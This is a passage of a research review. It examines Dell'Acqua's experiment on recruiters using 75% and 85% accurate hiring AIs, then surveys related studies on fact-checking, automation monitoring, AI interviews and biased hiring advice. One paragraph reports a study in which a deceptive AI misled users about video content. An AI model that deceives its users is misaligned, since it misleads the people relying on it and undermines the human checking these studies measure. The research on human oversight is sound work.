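An invented example shows why this matters. A recruiter works equally hard with either AI and always overrides one in ten of its correct recommendations. The 85% AI makes 15 subtle mistakes in 100 recommendations, and she catches six. The 75% AI makes the same 15 mistakes plus ten obvious ones, and she catches the same six and all ten obvious ones. Her joint accuracy is 85 − 8.5 + 6, or 82.5%, with the better AI and 75 − 7.5 + 16, or 83.5%, with the worse one. It is one percentage point higher with the worse AI, as in the experiment, even though her effort is the same.

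The difference in time has the same weakness. Recruiters may have spent ten extra seconds with the 75% AI because they knew it was wrong a quarter of the time, or because they were puzzling over advice that made no sense for the applicant. An AI with the same accuracy but more understandable mistakes might not have slowed them down.

The experiment tested only one algorithm at each accuracy level, so its standard errors don't account for how much the results would vary with a different pair of algorithms. Hiring more recruiters for the experiment wouldn't solve this problem.

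A better design would give each recruiter a different program from a pool with similar accuracy, so that the quirks of individual programs averaged out. The roughly 400 programs from the earlier experiment with software engineers would have been a natural source. Another design would randomly reverse about one in eight or nine of the 85% AI's correct recommendations. The resulting 75% AI would make all the original mistakes plus ten more per 100 recommendations. Random mistakes may be unusually easy to spot, but this design would directly test what happens when an employer degrades an AI it already has.

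### The descriptions of the AIs

Collins's second objection is that the two AIs' descriptions differed in praise as well as in the percentage. He suspects that the percentages had no effect, because people tend to react similarly to numbers in that range. He cites no study for this, and the recruiters had reason to care about the numbers because their bonus depended on accuracy. But his suspicion is hard to dismiss, because the recruiters' beliefs about their AI came largely from the description, where the praise and the percentage changed together.

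What an employer should do depends on whether the AI's accuracy or the praise for it caused the difference. In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter reads less because the AI is more accurate, so the employer has to choose between good advice and an attentive recruiter. If the praise caused the difference, the employer could keep the 85% accurate AI and describe it with less praise. With an error rate of 0.15, the AI could honestly be described as having performed well and making some mistakes.

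A study could separate the two factors by giving half the recruiters with each AI the warm wording and half the cool wording, with the true percentage in every case. If recruiters slowed down with the cool wording whichever AI they had, the wording would be responsible. Adding groups who read no percentage would test Collins's suspicion about the numbers.

The combined effect is still useful for some purposes. A company that sells more accurate software will probably also praise it more, so a firm that buys it gets both the accuracy and the praise. The difference in time between the two groups is good evidence about the effect of both together, at least for these two AIs, but weaker evidence for a theory about accuracy alone.

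### What the confidence-weighted score adds

Recruiters with the 85% AI averaged 0.21 lower on the confidence-weighted score than those with the 75% AI. Differences in who they chose to interview can explain less than half of that gap. Changing a wrong decision to a right one adds at most 9 points, from 1 to 10, when the recruiter is "extremely confident" both times, so one extra right decision per 100 raises the average by at most 0.09. At least 0.12 of the gap must come from how confident recruiters said they were.

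This calculation uses Dell'Acqua's best estimates, and both could be off by chance. If the true gap in right decisions were four points, it could account for the whole 0.21. But then the evidence for worse decisions would have to come from the gap in binary accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

One possible explanation for the remaining 0.12 is that recruiters with the 75% AI were more confident. When recruiters are right about three-quarters of the time, one more step of confidence on every decision raises their average score by about half a point, so an average difference of a quarter of a step would be enough. It would be odd for recruiters with the less accurate AI to be more confident, although reading for longer may have made them feel surer.

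These recruiters may instead have been better at recognising their own doubtful decisions. If they had been one step less confident in half of their wrong decisions, and otherwise the same, their average would have risen by about 0.12. Recognising doubtful decisions better would be a real improvement, because an employer could send those cases to a second recruiter.

Dell'Acqua doesn't report confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, so his results don't show which of these happened. An employer who only wants a list of people to interview would gain nothing from either, even if Dell'Acqua's registered plan made the confidence-weighted score the main test.

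### The estimate of what following the AI does

Dell'Acqua also tries to show why recruiters using the 85% AI did worse. He reports that following the AI more often lowered their performance. He got this result using *instrumental variables*, a method for estimating the effect of something the researcher didn't assign.

He couldn't simply compare recruiters who followed the AI often with recruiters who followed it rarely. Those who followed it rarely might have been better recruiters, or more stubborn ones. The lottery, however, gave some recruiters an AI that people follow more, and it did so regardless of skill. If the lottery affected accuracy only by changing how often recruiters followed advice, the effect of following would be

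effect of following = difference in accuracy / difference in follow rate

The two groups differ by about −1 point in binary accuracy and about 21 points in follow rate, which gives a ratio of about −0.05. Dell'Acqua calculates it as −0.041. On this estimate, going from never following the AI to always following it would lower accuracy by about four percentage points, but the standard error is almost eight points, so this is no evidence of harm. For the confidence-weighted score, the estimate is −1.08 with a standard error of 0.59, which also misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

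The larger problem is the assumption that the lottery affected decisions only through the follow rate. The two AIs gave different advice and were described differently, and following an AI that is right 85% of the time is not the same as following one that is right 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua's own theory also predicts that recruiters with a better AI read less, which could make their decisions worse even if they override the AI just as often.

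Stated confidence also violates the assumption, because two recruiters who follow the same recommendations can get different confidence-weighted scores. The calculation attributes the whole 0.21 gap to following recommendations, including the part that came from confidence.

A recruiter who always followed the 85% AI would be right 85% of the time, compared with 15% for one who never followed it, a difference of 70 points. For the 75% AI, the difference would be 50 points. An estimate of minus four therefore can't be the effect of following either AI.

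Even on a more generous reading, the estimate restates the original gap in different units and adds no evidence about its cause. That reading limits the estimate to the extra decisions on which recruiters followed the better AI and would have overridden the worse one. Following the AI could be harmful there if the recruiters' own judgement would have been better. But the two AIs sometimes gave opposite advice about the same applicant, so there is no common set of "followed" decisions to compare.

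### How far the setting generalises

Freelance recruiters who screen applications for a client they have never met are a good sample for studying outsourced recruitment. Dell'Acqua cites an estimate that outsourcing accounted for 36% of US job applications in 2018. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York State used an outside firm to hire more than 7,000 contact tracers from about 50,000 applicants.

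The freelancers' motives may differ from those of a firm's own recruiters. Many freelancers said their main goal was to satisfy the client and that they would follow the instructions faithfully. The job advertisement also mentioned possible further work. A salaried recruiter with a weekly quota has less reason to impress anyone with her work on each application, and might read less whichever AI she used. But she may also have to face the manager who ends up with a bad hire, which would give her a reason to check carefully.

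The short length of the task is a more serious limitation. Recruiters spent about ten to sixteen minutes on the scored applications, which is too short to show how attention changes over months of uneventful approvals. Comparing the first and second halves of the task can't show this either. In a real job, recruiters might become more complacent, or they might learn which applicants the software tends to misjudge.

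The applications also contained little information about each candidate. The advertisement warned recruiters of this and told them to "just do your best". Even careful reading couldn't reliably reveal the right answer, whereas in Dell'Acqua's model it always does. Checking whether each applicant holds a required licence would match the model more closely, because a proper check nearly always settles the question. The experiment therefore tested the theory where a careful recruiter had little to add, so a failure to find worse decisions here wouldn't show that they never occur.

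Employers judge applicants on more than mathematics. A recruiter may be worse than software at estimating numeracy but better at noticing that someone's experience doesn't suit the job. A better numeracy score could free the recruiter to spend time on the rest of the application. The experiment could not detect this benefit because recruiters were instructed to consider only mathematics.

Dell'Acqua also let recruiters interview as many applicants as they liked and counted all mistakes equally. An employer with ten interview slots has to rank applicants, and it loses nothing by wrongly rejecting the eleventh-best. Choosing an unsuitable person wastes one slot, while rejecting an outstanding one may be a much greater loss. Two AIs with the same joint accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to such an employer.

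Screening software has also changed. These AIs predicted a test score from survey answers, whereas a system built on a language model can give reasons for its recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation, though they had found no such effect in their earlier analysis of mostly older systems. An explanation gives a recruiter something specific to check, but it may also persuade her that she doesn't need to check.

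### Claims that go beyond the experiment

Both published estimates of the 85%-accurate AI's effect are slightly positive, contrary to Mollick's claim that recruiters decided worse with high-quality AI than with none. The plausible ranges are about −1 to 5 percentage points for binary accuracy and about −0.15 to 0.31 for the confidence-weighted score.

Dell'Acqua also splits the data by stage of the task, recruiting experience and previous use of AI advice. In all six subsets, recruiters with the 85% AI still did slightly better than unaided ones on both measures. None of these differences is statistically significant, and the subsets overlap, so they don't prove that the AI helped. But the published results include no case in which recruiters with this AI made worse decisions than those without AI.

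The claim does hold for a different experiment in the same extract. Mollick and his co-researchers gave consultants a problem they had chosen so that the AI would get it wrong. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, and those with AI 60% to 70%. That result shows what can happen when an AI fails on a particular task, whereas the recruiters' AI was right on most applications.

Mollick also writes that the better AI left recruiters "less skilled in their own judgment". To test this, Dell’Acqua would have had to take the AI away afterwards and see how well recruiters decided alone. He measured their unaided accuracy only on the first four applications, before they had seen any advice.

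Some of the overstatement comes from the paper itself. Its abstract says that recruiters with higher-quality AI were less accurate, without mentioning that this depends on the measure. It then concludes that the best joint performance may require a lower-quality AI. However, the 85% AI working alone was the most accurate option in the experiment that an employer could buy. The HBS AI Institute is right that Dell'Acqua does not go as far as recommending worse AI. The institute's own suggestions, such as signalling uncertainty on borderline cases or asking recruiters to engage before they see the advice, may be sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

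### Publication and replication

The paper appears to have no journal version, two years after Collins said in December 2024 that he expected a reasonably prestigious journal to publish it before long. The HBS AI Institute's 2026 summary cites the 2022 working paper. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a *Management Science* article whose references run to at least September 2025, also cites that version. In 2026, *Organization Science* published two of Dell'Acqua's later experiments on AI at work.

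Nobody appears to have published a replication. Dell'Acqua's experiment had 81 recruiters across the two groups. Going by his p-values, a repeat would need roughly 1,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point in binary accuracy. For the same chance of detecting a true gap of 0.21 on the confidence-weighted score, it would need about 180, and an experiment of the original size would detect that gap only about half the time. A repeat with the same two algorithms and descriptions could confirm that recruiters respond differently to this particular pair, but testing whether they respond to accuracy would require more algorithms, described in matching wording.

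## Other controlled experiments on AI quality and human effort

The closest test of Dell'Acqua's claim is a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They showed people an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, then measured how often people judged the statement correctly. Some estimates were nearly certain and others were close to 50%, so the same AI gave both strong and weak advice. If stronger advice reduces checking by enough to outweigh the better information, people should judge statements less accurately when the AI is more certain.

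### The fact-checking task

The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. For each statement, participants saw the AI's estimate and a link to a Google search, and used a slider to give their own probability that it was true. Anything above 50% counted as "true". A right answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate answers improved the participant's odds in a lottery for another $20. After each answer, participants learned whether the statement was true.

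The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access. Agarwal and colleagues *calibrated* its estimates, so that about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely were true. They explained this to participants in the instructions.

In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each and got 73.5% right. They would have got 73.3% right by accepting the AI's answer every time, but how people compared with the AI varied widely between statements. Agarwal and colleagues describe this variation with a function V(x), the chance that a person is right when the AI's estimate is x. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

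| AI's estimate that the statement is true (x) | Chance that a person is right, V(x) | Chance of being right by following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was outside that range.

### Why the shape of V matters

A function is *convex* if its graph never bends downwards, so that the average of its values at two points is at least as high as its value halfway between them. Suppose the AI rates one statement 57% likely and another 81% likely. According to the table, people get such statements right 64% and 79% of the time, an average of 71.5%. Now suppose a designer blurs the advice by showing 69%, the average of the two estimates, for both statements. The blurred estimate is still correct on average, but people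 now get only 69% of the statements right, 2.5 points lower than before.

Blurring the AI's advice can raise accuracy if effort drops sharply as the advice gets stronger. In Dell'Acqua's model with C = 0.1, the recruiter reads an application when she is 65% sure that the applicant is suitable, but not when she is 95% sure. Reading always gives her the right answer, so her accuracy averages 97.5% across the two. If the AI showed 80% for both, she would read both and get both right. Her V is not convex because it falls from 100% to 90% where she stops reading.

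Agarwal and colleagues estimated that V was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). They conclude that people should see the AI's exact estimate for every statement they decide on. They add that V could not have been convex in Dell'Acqua's experiment if a less precise AI really did raise overall accuracy there.

The conclusion about blurring assumes that people respond the same way to an estimate of 69% whether it is the AI's exact figure or an average of several. Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment to test this assumption.

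### Five ways of using the AI

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged statements under five designs. In two of them, the AI decided the statements where its estimate was close to 0% or 100%, and people decided the rest. The last column averages human time over all statements, counting zero for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
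|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People | The AI's exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People | One of three estimates: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's exact estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the share of the remaining statements that are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 |

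Showing people the AI's exact estimate raised accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with giving no individual advice. People also put in less effort, spending 8% less time, using outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%, and clicking the search link on 37% instead of 42%.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast this modest drop in effort with a drop of nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment, a figure that compares the two imperfect AIs with each other. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI put in about 7% less effort than unaided recruiters, which is close to the result for fact-checking.

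Effort also fell mostly where the AI's advice was strongest. People spent seven seconds less on statements that the AI rated more than 75% likely to be true, but only one second less on those between 25% and 75%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement, leaving aside the AI's advice, by 0.1 percentage points overall (standard error 0.2), which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimated loss was larger, at 2.7 points, on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely, but people can rely on strong advice from the AI in those cases.

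Reducing the AI's estimates to three levels made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.72). This fits the measured V, which is nearly straight within each of the three ranges, so averaging estimates within a range loses little. People didn't work harder with the three levels either, so the experiment provides no evidence that vaguer advice makes people more careful. It didn't test an AI that makes more errors but presents them as confidently as before, which could affect people differently.

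Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points and cut human time by more than half. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points to overall accuracy, a difference well within what chance could produce.

People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Statements that participants rated as certainly true were false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting people's underrating of the AI would add only 0.1. Recruiters may differ, since radiologists in an earlier study underrated the AI but were not overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do, but distrust outside advice more.

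### What happens with a much better model

V describes how people respond to an estimate, so Agarwal and colleagues could use it to predict results with a better AI without running another experiment. They gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web access |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
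| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixture of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide in the best mixture | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People add less than half a point to what the newer model achieves alone. They would still make the decision on about one statement in seven, but on most of those they are only slightly more likely than the model to be right.

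The second row is most relevant to Dell'Acqua's claim. When the AI's solo accuracy rises by 13 points, predicted joint accuracy rises by nine, even though V already includes the effect of people checking less when the advice is strong. The recruiters gained far less, if they gained at all, from a ten-point improvement in their AI.

The predicted nine-point gain assumes that people would respond to a 70% estimate from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. They might check less if they knew how much better the newer model was. Statements that the model can't settle with a web search are probably also hard for a person with a search engine, so people may add even less than predicted.

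The model's measured accuracy is probably too low as well. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

### Time spent on each case

Other experiments also find that people slow down when they have reason to doubt an AI. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) compared people with no AI, a helpful AI or a deceptive AI. By the third round, those with the deceptive AI took 1.5% longer than the unaided group on short videos. On long videos they took 24.1% less time than the unaided group, a smaller saving than people with the helpful AI had. The researchers suggest that some participants became suspicious and took time to verify the answers. Recruiters with the 75% AI, who took longer than unaided recruiters, may have done the same.

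In an experiment on decisions about events that unfold over time, *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) found that people's decisions depended on how accurate they thought a decision aid was, which could differ from its actual accuracy. This gives some support to Collins's objection about the praise in the descriptions of the two recruiting AIs. People also usually took longer to decide when they used the aid.

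*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Users with the tool spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement, yet their accuracy rose by 6.0%. The tool supplied citations, which may have made each check quicker without making it less thorough. The study didn't compare better and worse versions of the AI.

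The model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect time and accuracy to change by different amounts. In it, a worker checks an AI's draft and chooses how long to spend, weighing the time against the harm of missing a defect. If she believes the AI makes more errors, her best checking time stays the same or rises. In the simplest version, she stops checking once the chance of a remaining defect drops to a fixed level that doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

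If that level is 5%, she checks until 5% of drafts are defective, whether the AI's error rate is 25% or 15%. Joint accuracy is 95% in both cases, but she spends about a third less time checking with the better AI. Once the AI's error rate is below 5%, she stops checking, and any further improvement in the AI raises accuracy.

Dell'Acqua's results for binary accuracy and time resemble this pattern, since recruiters took much longer with the 75% AI and made about as many correct decisions. But in the model, the worker fixes every defect she finds, while recruiters often misjudged applications even when they looked closely.

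### Catching the machine's failures

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on how people supervise unreliable machines. In a flight simulator, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. If the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

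The software always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some participants and nine (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected people whose software had a constant detection rate to form a fixed opinion of it early and then stop watching closely.

The constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group caught significantly more of the software's failures in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

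When reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to the share of failures people caught. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people check less whenever a machine is more accurate. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each constant level had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

If people catch the same share of the software's failures at both reliability levels, the more reliable software gives a much better joint result. For example, if they catch 40% of failures, person and software together deal with 92.5% of faults when the software is 87.5% reliable, compared with about 74% when it is 56.25% reliable. To close that gap, people would have to catch a far larger share of the less reliable software's failures.

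The effect of constant reliability also depended on how much else people had to do. In a 1993 journal article, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh again found that, after about 20 minutes, people caught fewer failures when reliability was constant. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only one task. A recruiter in an office, who also has emails to answer and managers to call, may be closer to the participants who had to fly the simulator while watching the gauges.

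*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examines how strongly people react to an AI's error rate when they can see its failures. In the experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

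The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. People noticed the errors but reacted less than the error rates would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would value the chance at 45, 35 and 25 cents, a range of 20 cents instead of six. The bids might have been low because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves in the second part, so they could reasonably have expected more failures.

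Failures on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. This gives little support to the idea that obvious mistakes by the 75% AI made recruiters more careful, though bids measure willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people check it.

Studies that separate correct AI advice from incorrect advice show why errors are hard to find. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. With this help, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second gain was not statistically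 significant.

Across the full range of questions, the AI was wrong and unaided people were right on only 8.9%, so even someone who always knew when to choose the human answer could have added at most 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

Showing people data alongside an algorithm's prediction doesn't necessarily help them notice when the prediction is wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods in which people's performance collapsed when the prediction was badly wrong, even when the data didn't support it.

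### From errors caught to joint accuracy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes detecting errors from *synergy*, in which a person and an AI do better together than either alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the person must also leave the AI's correct answers unchanged.

A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how the two combine. A person forms an answer, sees the AI's advice and decides whether to switch. Let H be the person's solo accuracy and A the AI's. Let h be the share of right advice she accepts when her own answer was wrong, and f the share of wrong advice she accepts when her own answer was right. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then

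joint accuracy = H·A + H·(1 − A)·(1 − f) + (1 − H)·A·h

If a recruiter is right 72.3% of the time alone, accepts half of the right advice that would correct her, and accepts 30% of the wrong advice that would mislead her, she would be right about 81% of the time with an AI that is 85% accurate and about 77% of the time with one that is 75% accurate. To reach 81% with the less accurate AI while still accepting half of the right advice that would correct her, she would have to cut her acceptance of wrong advice from 30% to about 10%.

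A better algorithm can also fail to improve decisions for reasons unrelated to effort. In a study of restaurant inspections, Edward Glaeser and co-authors found that a more sophisticated algorithm had no added benefit over a simpler one. Inspectors might have put in less effort with the better algorithm, but the same result could arise if they overrode its advice or if the simple algorithm already captured most of what mattered for the decision.

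Recent research on very reliable systems is mainly concerned with people overriding them. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why people often get less out of such systems than they could. The article describes a pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which people working with an AI more accurate than they are do worse than the AI would alone, and gives examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching.

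The article's explanations are that people want to contribute something, underestimate how good the AI is, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. All three would make people intervene too much, whereas Dell'Acqua's theory is about people who do too little. The recruiters with the 85% AI fit the article's explanations better, because most of their mistakes came from rejecting correct advice.

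*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) shows that wanting to make a good impression can be enough to make people reject useful advice. Almog asked 220 people in the United States to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. They chose an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could then switch. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had followed the AI and compare them with other participants.

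When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people who expected the review switched about 72% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

Almog estimates that these people gave up advice that was right 85% of the time for their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, because an AI is right less often when it contradicts someone than it is overall. Based on the published averages, it was right in roughly three-quarters of these disagreements. The 60-point gap is more reliable, because it is the fall in accuracy (2.7 points) divided by the fall in how often people followed the AI (4.5 points of all rounds).

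Participants who expected the review did not spend significantly longer deciding whether to switch, and their first answers were no more accurate. They rejected more advice but showed no sign of checking it more carefully, so a lower follow rate alone is poor evidence that people are paying attention.

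## Evidence from hiring and other working settings

Most studies of AI at work compare people who have a tool with people who don't, so they provide little evidence about whether a more accurate tool makes people careless. None of the studies below was designed to vary the AI's accuracy, although one included two hiring AIs that happened to differ in accuracy. The studies can still show whether professionals make good decisions when they have good machine output, and a few can show whether professionals check that output.

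### Recruiters who read reports of AI interviews

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes. The software then writes the recruiter a report that rates each skill the job needs, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and gives an overall score out of 100.

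One experiment varied only whether recruiters saw the report from an AI interview. All 1,108 applicants, for four technical jobs, had completed the interview, and each was randomly assigned to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who didn't. Both groups of recruiters saw the résumé and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. A hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted.

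The other experiment tested the AI interview in live hiring for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. About three-quarters of them were invited to take it, and a quarter of those invited completed it. The remaining applicants went straight to a recruiter.

The table gives the share of shortlisted candidates who passed the final interview, counting people who didn't turn up as failures.

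| Experiment | Without the report | With the report | Difference in points (standard error) | People shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report shown or hidden | 29% | 46% | 17.5 (8.5) | 140 |
| Live hiring process | 34% | 54% | 20.0 (11.8) | 70 |

The difference is statistically significant where only the report varied (p = 0.034) but not in the live process (p = 0.149), where 19 out of 35 candidates passed in one group and 12 out of 35 in the other. After adjusting for the candidates' characteristics, both estimates are larger than 26 points and statistically significant.

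All the recruiters had a machine's score, and some also had a far more informative report, so the comparison only loosely resembles Dell'Acqua's. The recruiters who had the report chose better candidates.

Candidates shortlisted without the report had an average keyword score of 92 out of a possible 96.5, so the score could barely separate the strongest applicants. Résumés were also unreliable. In the live process, 21% of candidates who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé for which the AI gave them its lowest rating. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the interview transcripts and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had a skill. Recruiters with the report shortlisted candidates with keyword scores about 5.5 points lower, but these candidates were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating in every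 skill.

Dell'Acqua's AIs probably worked from much the same details his recruiters could read, whereas the micro1 report adds half an hour of answers to technical questions. A recruiter therefore loses little by skimming the résumé and relying on the report. Each report also links to the video and transcript, which recruiters on the platform mostly don't open. This looks like "falling asleep at the wheel," but they still chose better candidates.

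If the benefit comes from new information, it should be largest where résumés are least informative. Aka and colleagues tested this by training models on the platform's past data to predict who would pass the final interview. They then measured how often a model ranked a candidate who had passed above one who had failed. Adding the AI interview raised that share from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

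Aka and colleagues estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work in the live process from about 160 hours to 82. They calculated this from an assumed routine for working through applications and didn't measure how long recruiters spent on each candidate.

One weakness is that the study seems to have used few recruiters. The largest pile any recruiter received was 266 applicants, which is the whole no-report group for one of the four jobs. A single recruiter apparently handled that group, and perhaps each of the others too, so part of the gap could reflect differences in the recruiters' judgment. In the live process, people who completed a long interview may also have wanted the job more. Passing an interview is also not the same as doing the job well. Two of the paper's four authors work for micro1.

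### Seventy thousand applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied a larger hiring process in which an AI gathered information and people made every decision. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. A lottery assigned each applicant to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results. The AI didn't recommend anyone, and the study didn't vary the AI's quality.

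Recruiters made offers to 9.7% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.7% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. The share who started the job rose by 18%, and the share who stayed at least a month by 17%. Both increases were larger than the increase in offers, so recruiters weren't simply becoming more lenient. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no fall in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the improvement in retention lasted up to four months.

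In a survey, 48% of the firm's recruiters predicted lower retention among people the AI had interviewed, and only 13% predicted higher. Retention rose instead, and the most likely reason is that the AI covered more topics. It covered a median of nine of the 14 possible topics, compared with five for human interviewers, who more often cut an interview short.

The recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own (2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale) and wrote more positive comments about them, but gave those scores less weight in their decisions. The table shows how much an applicant's chance of an offer rose with each score, in percentage points per standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread). It covers applicants who came in person, because recruiters didn't always record scores for the others.

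| Score | After a human interview | After an AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Language test | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Analytical test | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The drop in the interview score's weight is statistically significant. The rise in the language test's weight is borderline significant when the calculation adjusts for the applicant's characteristics and for the recruiter.

Recruiters wrote the interview scores themselves in both cases, so they weren't discounting a machine's opinion. They may have trusted an impression from a recording less than one from a conversation, and so relied more on a test that didn't depend on the AI. People with automation bias would instead stop looking for independent evidence.

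Decisions also took longer after AI interviews. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, the median wait between interview and offer decision was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. A recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide at once, whereas an AI interview waits until somebody has time to review it. The longer wait therefore reflects time in a queue and doesn't show how carefully anyone listened to the interviews.

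*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post with the firm after the study ended.

### Biased recommendations

Bias is a useful test of human oversight because many employers and regulators rely on a person to catch it. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

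Each human-resources professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had got more sums right. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "generic" AI that took account of gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both.

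The professionals made little use of the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

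Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals leaned towards women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed in favour of men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased them against Italian applicants. An employer could therefore see low follow rates, conclude that staff were deciding for themselves, and still have the AI's bias in its hiring.

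The two AIs in this study also happened to differ in accuracy. The generic hiring AI was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%, because leaving out gender and nationality removed information that helped predict the sums. The professionals followed both equally often, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the more accurate AI much more. But Gaudeul and colleagues describe telling participants about discrimination, not accuracy. Some professionals may also have liked the generic AI's advice but disliked its bias, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

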